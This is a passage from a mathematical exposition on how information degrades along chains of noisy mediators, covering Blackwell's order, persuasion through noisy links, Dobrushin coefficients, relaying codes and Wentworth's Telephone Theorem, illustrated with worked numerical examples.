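- It cannot help someone who guesses among equally likely states and earns the same for each correct guess. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, prove this for signals with as many messages as states. The chance of a right guess is the largest entry in each row of the signal's matrix, added up and divided by the number of states. Pre-garbling replaces the entries of a row with averages of them, so the largest cannot grow. In the example with the clerk, the chance of guessing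 the state falls from 2/3 to 1/2.
- It does not change a ranking if it applies to both signals. If B = GA, then BN = GAN for any pre-garbling N. A worse mediator at the end of the chain is therefore worse for the receiver whatever signal arrives there, as long as that signal stays the same.

### Shannon's order

In 1958, Claude Shannon proposed a ranking of links that allows processing on both sides. Under *Shannon's order*, a link B ranks below a link A if B = MAN for some garblings M and N. In communication engineering, N is the sender's code and M is the receiver's decoding rule. Both sides want the message to get through, so it makes sense to judge a link by what it can do with suitable coding.

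Shannon's order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's. The stress test and the pilot are equivalent under it, because swapping the states and then the messages turns each into the other. But it no longer reflects usefulness for decisions, because a receiver who needs the pilot cannot swap a sound project for an unsound one.

Lämmel and Shikhman show that with two states and two messages, no set of payoffs makes usefulness to decision-makers match Shannon's order, and they extend this result to some larger cases. Under any payoffs with unequal stakes in the two states, some link differs in usefulness from its swapped copy, although the two are equal in Shannon's order. Under payoffs with equal stakes, the stress test and a 75% accurate signal are equally useful because both allow a correct guess three-quarters of the time, yet neither can reproduce the other even with processing on both sides.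 Lämmel and Shikhman obtain an equivalence only by changing both the definition of usefulness and the order. Their version of usefulness matches a broader order, also due to Shannon, in which the sender and the receiver may choose their coding and decoding rules together at random.

### A sender who faces a fixed noisy link

Suppose the board can choose its reports freely but has to send them through the 80% mediator. If the engineers heard the board directly, the board could produce any belief distribution that averages to the prior. Kosenko studies how much of this freedom remains when the mediator is fixed. For two states and two messages, the set of belief pairs that the sender can produce is shaped like a butterfly.

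To construct it, let u be the probability that the engineers hear "yes" if the project is sound, and v the probability if it is unsound. Without a mediator, the board could choose any u and v between 0 and 1. If the board sends "yes" with probability x through the 80% mediator, the engineers hear "yes" with probability 0.2 + 0.6x, so u and v must both lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The possible pairs (u, v) form a square.

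We next convert each point of the square into a pair of beliefs and plot the pairs. With an even prior, the engineers believe u/(u + v) after a "yes" and (1 − u)/(2 − u − v) after a "no". On the diagonal of the square, where u = v, the message carries no information about the project, so the whole diagonal collapses to the prior, (1/2, 1/2). The half where u is larger becomes one wing, with its tip at (0.8, 0.2), where the board is truthful. The other half becomes the opposite wing, with its tip at (0.2, 0.8), where the board always says the opposite of the truth. If the link were perfect, the wings would be two full squares that meet at (1/2, 1/2).

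The wings are much smaller than the limits on each belief alone suggest. Through the 80% link, either message can leave the engineers with any belief from 0.2 to 0.8. But if a "yes" leaves them at 0.6, a "no" must leave them between 0.3 and 0.467. Without the link, that range would be 0 to 0.5.

The pair of beliefs 0.2 and 0.6 is therefore impossible. To average to 1/2, they must occur with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which requires u = 0.9 and v = 0.6. But the mediator delivers "yes" at most 80% of the time. Exchanging the roles of the two words doesn't help, because "yes" would then have to arrive with probability 0.1 for a sound project, and its probability is at least 0.2.

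This distribution is nevertheless a mean-preserving contraction of the one that a truthful board produces through the same link, where the receiver's belief is 0.2 or 0.8. By the converse to the averaging rule, a mediator after the link could produce every such contraction, but the board comes before the link and can only change its input.

The same noise is less restrictive if it comes before the sender. Suppose the board's evidence is only 80% accurate but the engineers hear its reports exactly as sent. The board can then produce every contraction of the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8, including 0.2 and 0.6. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023) studies a platform in this position, which must base its messages to users on an imperfect prediction of the state. The platform has fewer ways to influence beliefs than a sender who sees the state exactly, because that sender could always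 imitate the prediction errors.

### A worse link need not shrink the butterfly

A link that is Blackwell less informative than another does not always limit the sender to fewer belief pairs. Kosenko states as a theorem that it does, but the two mediators from the beginning of this section are a counterexample.

If the 80% mediator briefs the suppressor, who then briefs the engineers, the two can be treated as one link. This combined link is a garbling of the 80% mediator, so it is Blackwell less informative. Yet a truthful board produces the pair of beliefs 0.2 and 0.6 through it, which no board can produce through the 80% mediator alone. The probability that the engineers hear "yes" ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 through the combined link, and from 0.2 to 0.8 through the 80% mediator. The two butterflies overlap, but neither contains the other, since only the 80% mediator allows the pair 0.2 and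 0.8.

Blackwell's theorem implies only that, for every report the board might make, the engineers' beliefs through the worse link are a contraction of their beliefs through the better one. The board may not be able to produce that contraction through the better link, because it speaks first and can't garble the link's output.

The butterfly does shrink if the worse link W equals the better link M with extra noise N *before* it, so that W = MN. Sending a report X through W then has the same effect as sending the report NX through M, and the board can add the noise N itself. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, calls W "input-degraded" from M and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that resembles Blackwell's theorem. With two messages, W is input-degraded from M exactly when the range of probabilities with which W can deliver a "yes"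 lies inside the range for M.

The suppressor's position therefore determines how it changes the board's options. If the suppressor comes before the 80% mediator, a "yes" arrives with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. This is inside the range from 0.2 to 0.8, so adding the suppressor there only removes options. Adding it after the 80% mediator removes some options and creates others.

### When more noise helps the sender

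Some of the new options can be worth having. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the judge convicts at a belief of 0.5 or more, and a prosecutor who designs the investigation can get 60% of defendants convicted. Now suppose a clerk delivers the result to the judge and reports it correctly 80% of the time.

If the defendant is guilty, an incriminating result can reach the judge with probability at most 0.8. At that maximum, the result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 if it reaches the judge with probability 0.8 × 3/7 = 0.343 when the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor can arrange this by having the investigation incriminate about 24% of innocent defendants. The judge then convicts with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.343 = 0.48, which is the highest probability the prosecutor can achieve.

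Suppose an assistant takes the result from the clerk and turns one in five exonerating results into incriminating ones, and the prosecutor now runs an investigation that always finds the truth. If the defendant is guilty, an incriminating result reaches the judge with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. If the defendant is innocent, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The judge's belief after such a result is again exactly 0.5, and the conviction rate is 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.504.

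A second source of error therefore raises the conviction rate from 48% to 50.4%. The assistant's errors incriminate some innocent defendants, which the prosecutor wanted to do anyway, but they also restore some of the incriminating results against guilty defendants that the clerk got wrong. The prosecutor works before the clerk, so can't correct the clerk's errors.

Tsakas and Tsakas (2018), in *Noisy Persuasion*, conclude that more noise often helps the sender, but that it cannot help when the links have what they call "similar basic structures". With two messages, links that err equally often in both directions are a clear example. The 68% mediator delivers a "yes" with a probability between 0.32 and 0.68, which is within the 80% mediator's range, so replacing the 80% mediator with the 68% one only removes options. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding,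 or Misinformation*, cite a similar earlier finding that the sender does worse when a symmetric link becomes noisier.

This is consistent with the remark by Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, that noise cannot help in persuasion because the sender could commit to replicate it. That holds when the sender's alternative is a perfect link. Without the clerk and the assistant, the prosecutor would have 60%, and no noise improves on that. The remark doesn't cover adding a second noisy link after one the sender already faces. It also depends on commitment, and Le Treust and Tomala contrast it with work by Blume, Board and Kawamura on senders who cannot commit, where noise may make people better off.

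### Many cases through one link

A sender with many similar cases can recover much of the information that a link loses to noise. Le Treust and Tomala consider n independent copies of the same problem and let the sender use the link k times in total. They bound the sender's average payoff with the link's *capacity*, the largest mutual information between its input and output over all input distributions. If the capacity is C bits, the sender can do no better than someone who speaks directly to the receiver but whose messages carry at most kC/n bits about each case. This is because whatever reaches the receiver is a garbling of what the sender put into the link, so it carries at most kC bits about all n cases together.

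The sender usually can't reach the bound with a single case, but can get as close to it as desired by coding a large number of cases together. The mathematics of coding over noisy links goes back to Shannon, but Shannon's receiver simply accepts the decoded message. Le Treust and Tomala also had to show that a receiver who works out the correct posterior would, in almost every case, hold a belief close enough to the intended one to choose the intended action.

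Their own example has too few messages but no random noise. A firm presents projects that are equally likely to be good or bad to investors who gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 from a bad one, so they approve a project only if they believe it is good with probability at least 7/8. With one yes-or-no message per project, the firm can get 4/7 of them approved, or 57%. If it has only half as many messages as projects and uses them on half of the projects, investors approve 2/7 of all projects, or 29%. The firm does better by presenting the projects in pairs. It sends a "yes" if both are good, with probability 1/6 if only one is, and never if both are bad. A "yes" arrives a third of the time, and each project in the pair is then good with probability 7/8, so investors approve both and the approval rate rises to 33%. Coding larger groups of projects together raises the rate towards a limit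 of about 52%, compared with 57% when messages are not restricted.

Coding many cases together can make up for almost all of the noise the clerk adds to the prosecutor's reports. A clerk who is right 80% of the time has a capacity of 0.278 bits, slightly less than the 0.281 bits that the prosecutor's best investigation without a clerk carries about each defendant. By the theorem, a prosecutor with many independent defendants, who uses the clerk once for each, can get close to a 59.9% conviction rate by coding all the results together. Handling each defendant separately gives 48%.

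For a sender with this many cases, only a link's capacity matters, and because capacity is a single number, any two links can be compared. The order of the mediators still affects capacity, which is 0.092 bits when the 80% mediator comes before the suppressor and 0.073 bits when it comes after.

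## How much information each link loses, and what survives a long chain

By Blackwell's theorem, each person in a signal chain is at least as well informed about the state as the next. The theorem does not measure the loss, so we can't use it to determine whether engineers' reports lose a little accuracy or nearly all of it after passing through three layers of management. We also need a measure of the loss at each link and a rule for combining the losses.

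### The Dobrushin coefficient

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no message can occur under both. The columns of the board's 90% signal are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the distance between them is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. With an even prior, the best guess between two states is right with probability 1/2 plus half of this distance, so here the probability is 1/2 + 0.8/2 = 0.9.

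A link's *Dobrushin coefficient* is the largest total variation distance between any two of its columns. Each column gives the probabilities of the mediator's possible reports after one message, so the coefficient measures how much the report can depend on the message received. It is 1 for a faithful mediator, 0.6 for the 80% mediator, 0.5 for the suppressor who reports half the bad news as good, and 0 for someone who always says "yes".

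Roland Dobrushin showed in 1956 that the coefficient is also the largest share of any distance that can survive the link, as Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) explain in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*. To see why, suppose the mediator's incoming message has one distribution if the project is sound and another, at distance t, if it is unsound. Removing what the two distributions have in common leaves t times the difference between two other distributions, a and b. After the link, the difference is t times the difference between Ga and Gb. Both are averages of the columns of G, so they cannot be further apart than the two columns that differ most. The new distance is therefore at most t times the coefficient.

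Applying this at every link gives a bound for the whole chain. If d(X) is the distance between the columns of X and η(G) is the coefficient of G, then

d(Gₙ … G₁X) ≤ η(Gₙ) × … × η(G₁) × d(X).

For the board and two 80% mediators, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.288. The engineers can therefore be right with probability at most 0.5 + 0.288/2 = 0.644, which is their actual accuracy.

The bound is exact when there are two states and every message is "yes" or "no". The distance between a matrix's columns is then the absolute value of its determinant, and the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. This is why swapping the suppressor and the 80% mediator did not change the chance of guessing the state correctly. In either order, the distance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the chance is 0.65.

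With more messages, the product is only an upper bound. It can fall while the receiver's information improves, as when the noisy chief executive replaces the faithful one. It can also stay at 1 while information is lost. Suppose the reports are ratings from 1 to 4. Each mediator leaves the rating unchanged half of the time and otherwise moves it one step, up or down with equal probability, except that a 1 can only go up and a 4 can only go down. A 1 becomes 1 or 2, and a 4 becomes 3 or 4. The columns for 1 and 4 do not overlap, so each link has a coefficient of 1 and the product never falls.

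Treating each pair of mediators as a single link solves the problem here. After two mediators, a 1 has become 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, and a 4 has become 4, 3 or 2 with the same probabilities. The distance between these columns is 3/4, and no other two columns are further apart. Twenty mediators make ten pairs, so they leave at most 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056 of the original distance.

### How much of a decision's value survives

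The coefficient also limits how useful a report can be in decisions other than guessing. The 80% mediator in effect passes on the message 60% of the time and otherwise reports a coin toss. If the mediator also told the engineers which it had done, then 60% of the time they would learn everything the mediator had heard, and otherwise they would learn nothing. The report would then raise their expected payoff by exactly 60% as much as the mediator's own message would. Without that extra information, the real report adds at most 60%. The same argument applies to every link with two incoming messages, whatever its coefficient and however many states there are.

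If there are only two states, the limit holds for any number of messages. Raginsky (2016), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities and Φ-Sobolev Inequalities for Discrete Channels*, shows that the gain from a signal in any two-state decision problem is a *Φ-divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, built from a convex function. Total variation distance is one example. Joel Cohen and colleagues had already proved that the share of any Φ-divergence that survives a link is at most the link's Dobrushin coefficient.

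The coefficient sets a minimum loss. For some decisions the loss equals that minimum, and for others it is much larger. For the investment that gains 3 or loses 1, the board's 90% signal is worth 0.30. The suppressor reduces that value to 0.15, and the 80% mediator reduces it to zero, although the mediator's coefficient would allow up to 0.18 to remain.

With three states, the limit can fail. Suppose the board knows which of three suppliers is the fraud and tells a mediator, who clears one of the two honest suppliers at random. Any two columns of this link overlap by half, so its coefficient is 1/2. The link loses information, but hearing the mediator is worth as much as hearing the board to a buyer choosing one supplier, because that buyer needs only one cleared name.

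### Mutual information

A *strong data-processing inequality* sharpens the ordinary data-processing inequality by adding a factor below 1:

I(θ; m′) ≤ κ × I(θ; m),

where m is the message that the mediator hears, m′ is the one sent, and κ depends only on the link. The best possible κ is the largest share of mutual information that can survive the link, whatever the incoming message has to do with the state. As with distances, the shares multiply along the chain, so

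I(θ; mₙ) ≤ κₙ × … × κ₁ × I(θ; m₀).

Rudolf Ahlswede and Péter Gács started this line of work in 1976. For a link that errs with probability e in both directions, κ is (1 − 2e)², the square of the Dobrushin coefficient. For the mediator that is right 80% of the time, κ is 0.36.

| | Accuracy | Mutual information (bits) | Ceiling from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the board's signal | 0.90 | 0.531 | – |
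| after one 80% mediator | 0.74 | 0.173 | 0.191 |
| after two | 0.644 | 0.061 | 0.069 |

The square arises because entropy is flat at its peak, where the belief is 1/2. Near that point, the number of bits a signal carries is proportional to the square of the belief's distance from 1/2. A link that reduces this distance to 60% of its previous value therefore reduces the information to about 36%.

A link's κ is at most its Dobrushin coefficient, and the two can be equal. Polyanskiy and Wu show that κ can be calculated by assigning a number to each incoming message and each outgoing one, then choosing those numbers and the frequencies of the incoming messages to maximize the squared correlation between the incoming and outgoing numbers. For the 80% mediator, κ is 0.36, reached when "yes" and "no" are equally common. For the suppressor, the squared correlation is p/(1 + p), where p is the frequency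 of incoming good news. This approaches 1/2 as bad news becomes very rare, so κ is 1/2, the same as the Dobrushin coefficient.

The two measures therefore disagree about which mediator does more damage. By the Dobrushin coefficient it is the suppressor (0.5 against 0.6), and by mutual information it is the 80% mediator (0.36 against 0.5). Suppose that a truthful board speaks through ten mediators of one type:

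| | Chance of guessing the state | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ten 80% mediators | 0.5030 | 0.000026 |
| ten suppressors | 0.5005 | 0.000488 |

After ten suppressors, only about one report in 2,000 is a "no", but a "no" proves the project is unsound. After ten 80% mediators, every report shifts the engineers' belief by 0.003. Someone who would cancel a project only when certain it is unsound should prefer the suppressors.

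A link may also lose information without always losing at least some fixed share of it. Suppose each mediator adds a normally distributed error to the number it passes on, and the only restriction is on the average square of the numbers sent. A sender can put the information into rare but enormous numbers, which the error hardly affects, so κ is 1. For such links, Polyanskiy and Wu replace κ with a curve that gives the most information that can come out for each amount that goes in.

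### Error rates that change along the chain

If every link errs with probability e in both directions and the prior is even, each link multiplies the belief's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2e. Starting from a known state, the accuracy after n links is

1/2 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ / 2.

With e = 0.1, ten links leave an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.8¹⁰/2 = 0.554, close to a blind guess. Careful mediators only postpone the decline:

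| Error per link | Accuracy after 10 links | Accuracy after 100 links | Links needed to halve the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.503 | 0.500 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.554 | 0.500 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 0.909 | 0.566 | 34 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.909 | 346 |

If every link has the same error rate above zero, accuracy falls toward 1/2 as the chain grows. Accuracy can stay above 1/2 if later links are better than earlier ones and improve quickly enough.

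Suppose the k-th link errs with probability 1/(2(k + 1)), so the error rates are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on. The k-th link then multiplies the distance from 1/2 by k/(k + 1). After n links, the product 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) simplifies to 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as the chain grows, so no information survives in the limit, even though the links' error rates also go to zero.

Now suppose the k-th link errs with probability 1/(2(k + 1)²), which gives error rates of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. The factor is 1 − 1/(k + 1)² = k(k + 2)/(k + 1)², and the product after n links is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2. The receiver's accuracy never falls below 3/4, and the possible beliefs converge to 1/4 and 3/4.

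The general rule for symmetric links with error rates below 1/2 is that information survives exactly when the error rates have a finite sum. (A rate of exactly 1/2 is pure noise and destroys everything at once. A mediator who errs more than half of the time is as useful as one who errs correspondingly less, so we can replace e by 1 − e.) The proof takes two inequalities:

- If the sum is infinite, use 1 − x ≤ exp(−x). The product of the factors 1 − 2eₖ is at most exp(−2(e₁ + … + eₙ)), which goes to zero.
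- If the sum is finite, go far enough along the chain that the remaining error rates add up to less than 1/4. Since (1 − x)(1 − y) ≥ 1 − x − y, the remaining factors have a product of at least 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The factors before that point are finite in number and none is zero, so the whole product is above zero.

The expected number of misreports is the sum of the error rates. When the error rates are 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, this sum is only about 0.32, even though the chain has infinitely many mediators. Each time a message is sent, the misreports therefore eventually stop, and every later mediator repeats the same word. When the error rates are 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, the expected number of misreports is infinite and the word never stops changing.

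### Why beliefs always settle

Beliefs settle along every signal chain, whatever its links, even if the messages keep changing. For example, if every mediator reverses what they hear, and everyone knows it, the message changes at every link while the belief stays the same.

The proof uses the fact that beliefs form a martingale when read up the chain, from the receiver to the sender. Suppose a gambler moves up the chain from person n, trading a share whose price is the current person's belief. The gambler buys when the price is 0.4 or less and sells when it is 0.6 or more. Each completed round earns at least 0.2, and a share left unsold at the end loses at most the 0.4 paid for it. Trading at the prices of a martingale earns nothing on average, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2.

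Because this limit does not depend on n, with probability one the beliefs swing between 0.4 or less and 0.6 or more only finitely often, even in an endless chain. The same argument works for any other two numbers. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 converges if it swings across every gap only finitely often, so the beliefs converge with probability one. This is the *backward martingale theorem*, applied to beliefs. With more than two states, the theorem applies to the probability of each state separately.

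The theorem also shows that the limit belief is the posterior given all the permanent features of the messages. A feature is *permanent* if someone who hears only the messages after some point in the chain can work it out, however late that point is. One example is the word that everyone ends up repeating.

The proof begins with the limit belief, which is itself permanent because dropping the first thousand messages does not change a limit. By the Markov property, someone who hears message k and all later ones holds the same belief as person k. That listener also knows whether any given permanent feature is present. So, among projects with the feature, person k's average belief equals the share that are sound. Since this holds for every k, it also holds for the limit. A belief that depends only on permanent features and has the right average for each of them is, by definition, the posterior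 given those features.

The variance of a belief is at most 1/4, so in a finite chain of any length, at most 25 links can reduce it by 0.01 or more. Across every other link, the average squared gap between neighbours' beliefs is below 0.01.

### A feature that no link alters

Suppose the company has a northern and a southern site with equally many projects. In the north 70% of projects are sound, and in the south 30% are. The board's message names the site and adds a verdict that is right 90% of the time. Each mediator always gets the site right but passes on the verdict correctly only 80% of the time:

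| G | hears "north, yes" | hears "north, no" | hears "south, yes" | hears "south, no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends "north, yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| sends "north, no" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| sends "south, yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| sends "south, no" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Someone who hears the board directly assigns probability 0.955 to a northern project being sound after a "yes" and 0.206 after a "no". After ten mediators, these probabilities are 0.702 and 0.698. The message still identifies the site but conveys almost nothing about the verdict, so as the chain grows, beliefs converge to 0.7 for northern projects and 0.3 for southern ones.

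The matrix consists of two blocks with zeros everywhere else. Its Dobrushin coefficient is 1 because no northern message can turn into a southern one. The links in the rating example also have a coefficient of 1, but a long chain of them eventually loses all the information. A test by Ahlswede and Gács, which Polyanskiy and Wu report, distinguishes the two cases. It uses a graph that joins each incoming message that can occur to each outgoing message it can become. If the graph is connected, then for the given frequencies of incoming messages, the link always loses at least some fixed share of the mutual information. The graph for the ratings is connected, since neighbouring ratings can turn into the same one. The graph for the two sites has two separate pieces, and the link preserves the information about which piece a message belongs to.

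If every link is the same, a feature survives a long chain only if each link preserves it without error. If each mediator confused the two sites once in a thousand reports, then after a thousand mediators, engineers who heard "north" would assign the north site a probability of only 0.527, even if the first mediator had received a perfect report.

### The Telephone Theorem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published a similar result, *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), on the discussion site LessWrong. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Wentworth reasons that mutual information with the original message can never rise along the line or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and late steps can lose very little. He then shows that a step loses nothing only if some function of the message before the step always equals some function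 of the message after it, and these functions carry all the remaining information about the original. In the game, the length of the message might survive. In a sealed box of gas, the energy, volume and number of molecules stay fixed while the positions of the molecules become unpredictable.

Wentworth suggests that most of the abstractions people use are summaries of the information that remains relevant at a distance.

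A commenter on the post wrote that "the mathematics itself seems pretty tautological to me", but added that the proof was not trivial and the result was interesting. The commenter read the theorem as claiming that the posterior is all one needs to keep from a later message to predict the original one, and that neighbouring posteriors grow closer together in the long run. The first claim is true by the definition of a posterior, but the second is less tautological. An elementary argument shows that the amount of information levels off, since it falls along the chain and has a lower bound, but showing that beliefs also become steady takes a further step.

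Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, supply that step. They prove that the posteriors converge in probability, meaning that a noticeable gap from the limit becomes ever less likely. (The backward martingale theorem gives slightly more, since it shows that beliefs converge on each single occasion, apart from a set of occasions with probability zero.) Their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, restates the theorem with Wentworth's unnamed functions replaced by what they are, the posteriors. In this form, they argue, it is easier to see what does not follow:

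- The surviving summary need not be small. The theorem also holds for a chain of faithful mediators, who preserve everything.
- The functions need not be equal at any step. The chain with error rates of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on is an example. Its beliefs approach 1/4 and 3/4, but each person's belief is always slightly closer to 1/2 than the previous person's.

The example also contradicts the popular summary of the theorem, that a long chain either conserves information perfectly or loses it completely. Every link in that chain loses some information, but half of the original advantage over guessing survives. Wentworth discusses this possibility in a section of the post about a "loophole". In the post's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a small random error in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string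 ever matches its predecessor exactly, but the errors average out over more and more strings. If one copy has a standard error of σ, the average length after any number of rounds still measures the original with a standard error below σ.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that the theorem describes only the infinite limit. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone nearby but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so most useful summaries apply at intermediate distances. Wentworth agreed, and also accepted that an earlier claim to have shown that the summaries are low-dimensional was too strong. As a step towards a finite version, the appendix proposes looking for plateaus, where links lose little information. These must exist because a chain cannot lose more information than it starts with. If a chain of n links starts with one bit, at least one link loses no more than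 1/n of a bit.

### Mediators who relay long streams

Mediators can lose much less information if they use the same noisy link more than once, instead of only once as assumed so far. Suppose each link reverses a word 10% of the time. If every person says the word three times and the next person takes the majority, the error per link falls to 2.8%, and accuracy after ten links rises from 0.554 to 0.781. With five repetitions, accuracy rises to 0.921.

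A chain with repeated messages is still a signal chain. Each message is now a whole stream of words, and the bounds apply to the larger matrices. A fixed number of repetitions only postpones the decline in information, because the error per link stays constant. To keep the total error small over m links, the error per link has to be below about 1/m. Repetition reduces errors exponentially, so the number of repetitions needs to grow only with the logarithm of m. But if everyone waits for all the repetitions before speaking, the message takes about m log m steps to arrive.

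Ling and Scarlett (2021), in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, reduce this to a time proportional to m. Their scheme works for links that err at most once in 48 uses:

- Most people repeat each word as soon as they hear it.
- Every fourth person waits for three words, takes the majority and says it three times.
- Every sixteenth person waits for nine words, takes the majority of three majorities and says it nine times, and so on for higher powers of four.

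The error stays at or below 1/48 from one level to the next. A block of words that crosses four stretches, each with an error of at most 1/48, arrives wrong with probability at most 1/12. A majority of three blocks is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has probability at most 3 × (1/12)² = 1/48. The waiting adds up to at most m × (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + …) = 4m steps, because long waits are rare enough. For noisier links, everyone first repeats each word a fixed number of times.

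The *information velocity* is the number of links that a word can cross per step with a small chance of error. Ling and Scarlett show that it is at most (1 − 2e)², where e is the probability that a link errs. The same number limits mutual information at a single link. For links that err 10% of the time, the limit is 0.64 links per step, while their method guarantees only 1/52. Yury Polyanskiy posed the problem in 2015, and Leonard Schulman pointed out that his 1994 paper with Sridhar Rajagopalan already implied a velocity above zero, by a method that requires exponential computation.

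Huleihel, Polyanskiy and Shayevitz (2019), in *Relaying One Bit Across a Tandem of Binary-Symmetric Channels*, study a single mediator who relays one bit between two noisy links and may base each signal on everything heard so far. The receiver's chance of getting the bit wrong falls exponentially with the number of uses, and they ask at what rate. They conjectured that for very noisy links, adding the mediator and the second link does not reduce this rate. Ling and Scarlett (2023), in *Optimal 1-bit Error Exponent for 2-hop Relaying with Binary-Input Channels*, recall their earlier proof that the conjecture holds at every noise level, and that the best rate over two symmetric links is the rate of the worse link alone.

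Relaying is easier over an *erasure* link, which sometimes drops a word but never changes it, so a mediator who hears a word knows it is correct. If the link drops 10% of words, a mediator who keeps repeating a word needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 steps on average to get it across. *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* (2026) is a paper on chains of such links.

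## When the receiver or a mediator has other information

So far the engineers have seen only the last message, and each mediator only the message before their own. In a real company, the engineers may have their own evidence, the team leader may have visited the site, and the board may have two ways of reaching the engineers. Only some of the earlier results still hold in these cases.

### A worthless message that can reveal the state

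Suppose the project is equally likely to be sound (θ = 1) or unsound (θ = 0). A fair coin, Z, shows 1 or 0 independently of the project. An informant who knows the state reports θ + Z modulo 2, so the report is true when the coin shows 0 and false when it shows 1.

On its own, this report is uninformative. It equals 1 with probability one half whether or not the project is sound, so the two columns of its matrix are the same, and the board's 90% signal is Blackwell more informative. But engineers who saw the coin can undo the reversal and learn the state for certain. The coin doesn't improve the board's signal, which still lets them guess right 90% of the time. These engineers should therefore prefer the report, even though Blackwell's order ranks it lower.

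Knowing a report's source can play the same role as the coin. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of truthful and fake sources, each of which would reveal the state to a reader who knew its type. For a reader who sees only the reports, the information from the two types can cancel out.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which compares signals for someone who has no other signal. The engineers are choosing between two pairs of signals, the report with the coin and the board's message with the coin. The theorem ranks the pair with the report higher.

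Like the independent consultant's signal, the report is a garbling of the board's signal only *in distribution*. A chief executive could reproduce its matrix by ignoring the board and tossing a private coin. The report is not garbled *in fact*, because nobody made it from the board's message. Checking the Markov property for the state and the two messages does not reveal the difference, because the report is 1 half of the time in both states, whatever the board said. The difference appears only when we include the coin, since the report still depends on the state given both the board's message and the coin.

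### Why a message garbled in fact never overtakes its source

Suppose a mediator hears m and sends m′ with probability G(m′ | m), whatever the state is and whatever Z shows. Here Z can be any other information the receiver has, including information about the state. Then

P(m′, z | θ) = Σₘ G(m′ | m) P(m, z | θ).

So the pair (m′, Z) is a garbling of (m, Z). The garbling matrix applies G to the message and leaves z unchanged. By Blackwell's theorem, a receiver who holds Z is at least as well off with m as with m′ in every decision. An engineer with the board's message could roll the mediator's die herself and still have Z.

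The argument still works if the mediator uses Z, because a receiver who has Z can use it in the same way. For example, a mediator might reverse the board's word whenever the coin shows 1. Engineers who see the coin can recover exactly what the board said, while engineers who don't see it learn nothing. The result fails only if the mediator's message contains information about the state that is in neither m nor Z.

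Other information can change how much a receiver loses from a garbling. If the informant's report passes through the 80% mediator, engineers without the coin are no worse off, because the report was already useless to them. For engineers with the coin, the chance of guessing right falls from 100% to 80%.

### Reveal or refine

The comparison by Brooks and colleagues mentioned earlier is stricter because it requires signal A to do at least as well as signal B whatever other sources a person has. A meets this requirement exactly when each of its messages either reveals the state or *refines* B's message, meaning that it determines which message B sent.

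One direction is easy to prove, because someone who knows the state can gain nothing from B, and someone who knows B's message can do whatever a person with B would do.

For the other direction, suppose that some message s of A can occur in two states and does not determine B's message. Then two cases compatible with s differ in both the state and B's message. Let a third source report "one of these two cases" when either occurs, and report the state otherwise. Someone with B and the third source always knows the state, but someone with A and the third source cannot tell which state holds when either of the two cases occurs. B is therefore worth more than A for guessing the state.

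The board's signal fails this test against the 80% mediator's version of it, because the board's "yes" neither reveals the state nor determines what the mediator said. There must therefore be a third source that makes the mediator's version more useful than the board's signal. One example is an auditor who knows the state and reveals only whether the mediator's report was right. Engineers who hear the mediator and the auditor always learn the state, while those who hear the board and the auditor can do no better than follow the board, which is right 90% of the time.

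This is consistent with the proof above, which assumed that the mediator's errors were unrelated to Z, whereas the auditor's verdict depends on those errors. Hearing the board directly is therefore always at least as good when the engineers' other information comes from a site visit or an independent consultant, but it may not be when that information is a check on the mediator's report. A mediator who merges messages without randomising doesn't cause this problem, because the board's message then determines the report and the refinement condition holds.

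Brooks and colleagues find the same condition starting from weaker comparisons. One of these is sufficiency, which requires only that B's message adds no information about the state for someone who has A's. If sufficiency must hold whatever other signals a person has, the condition is again reveal-or-refine.

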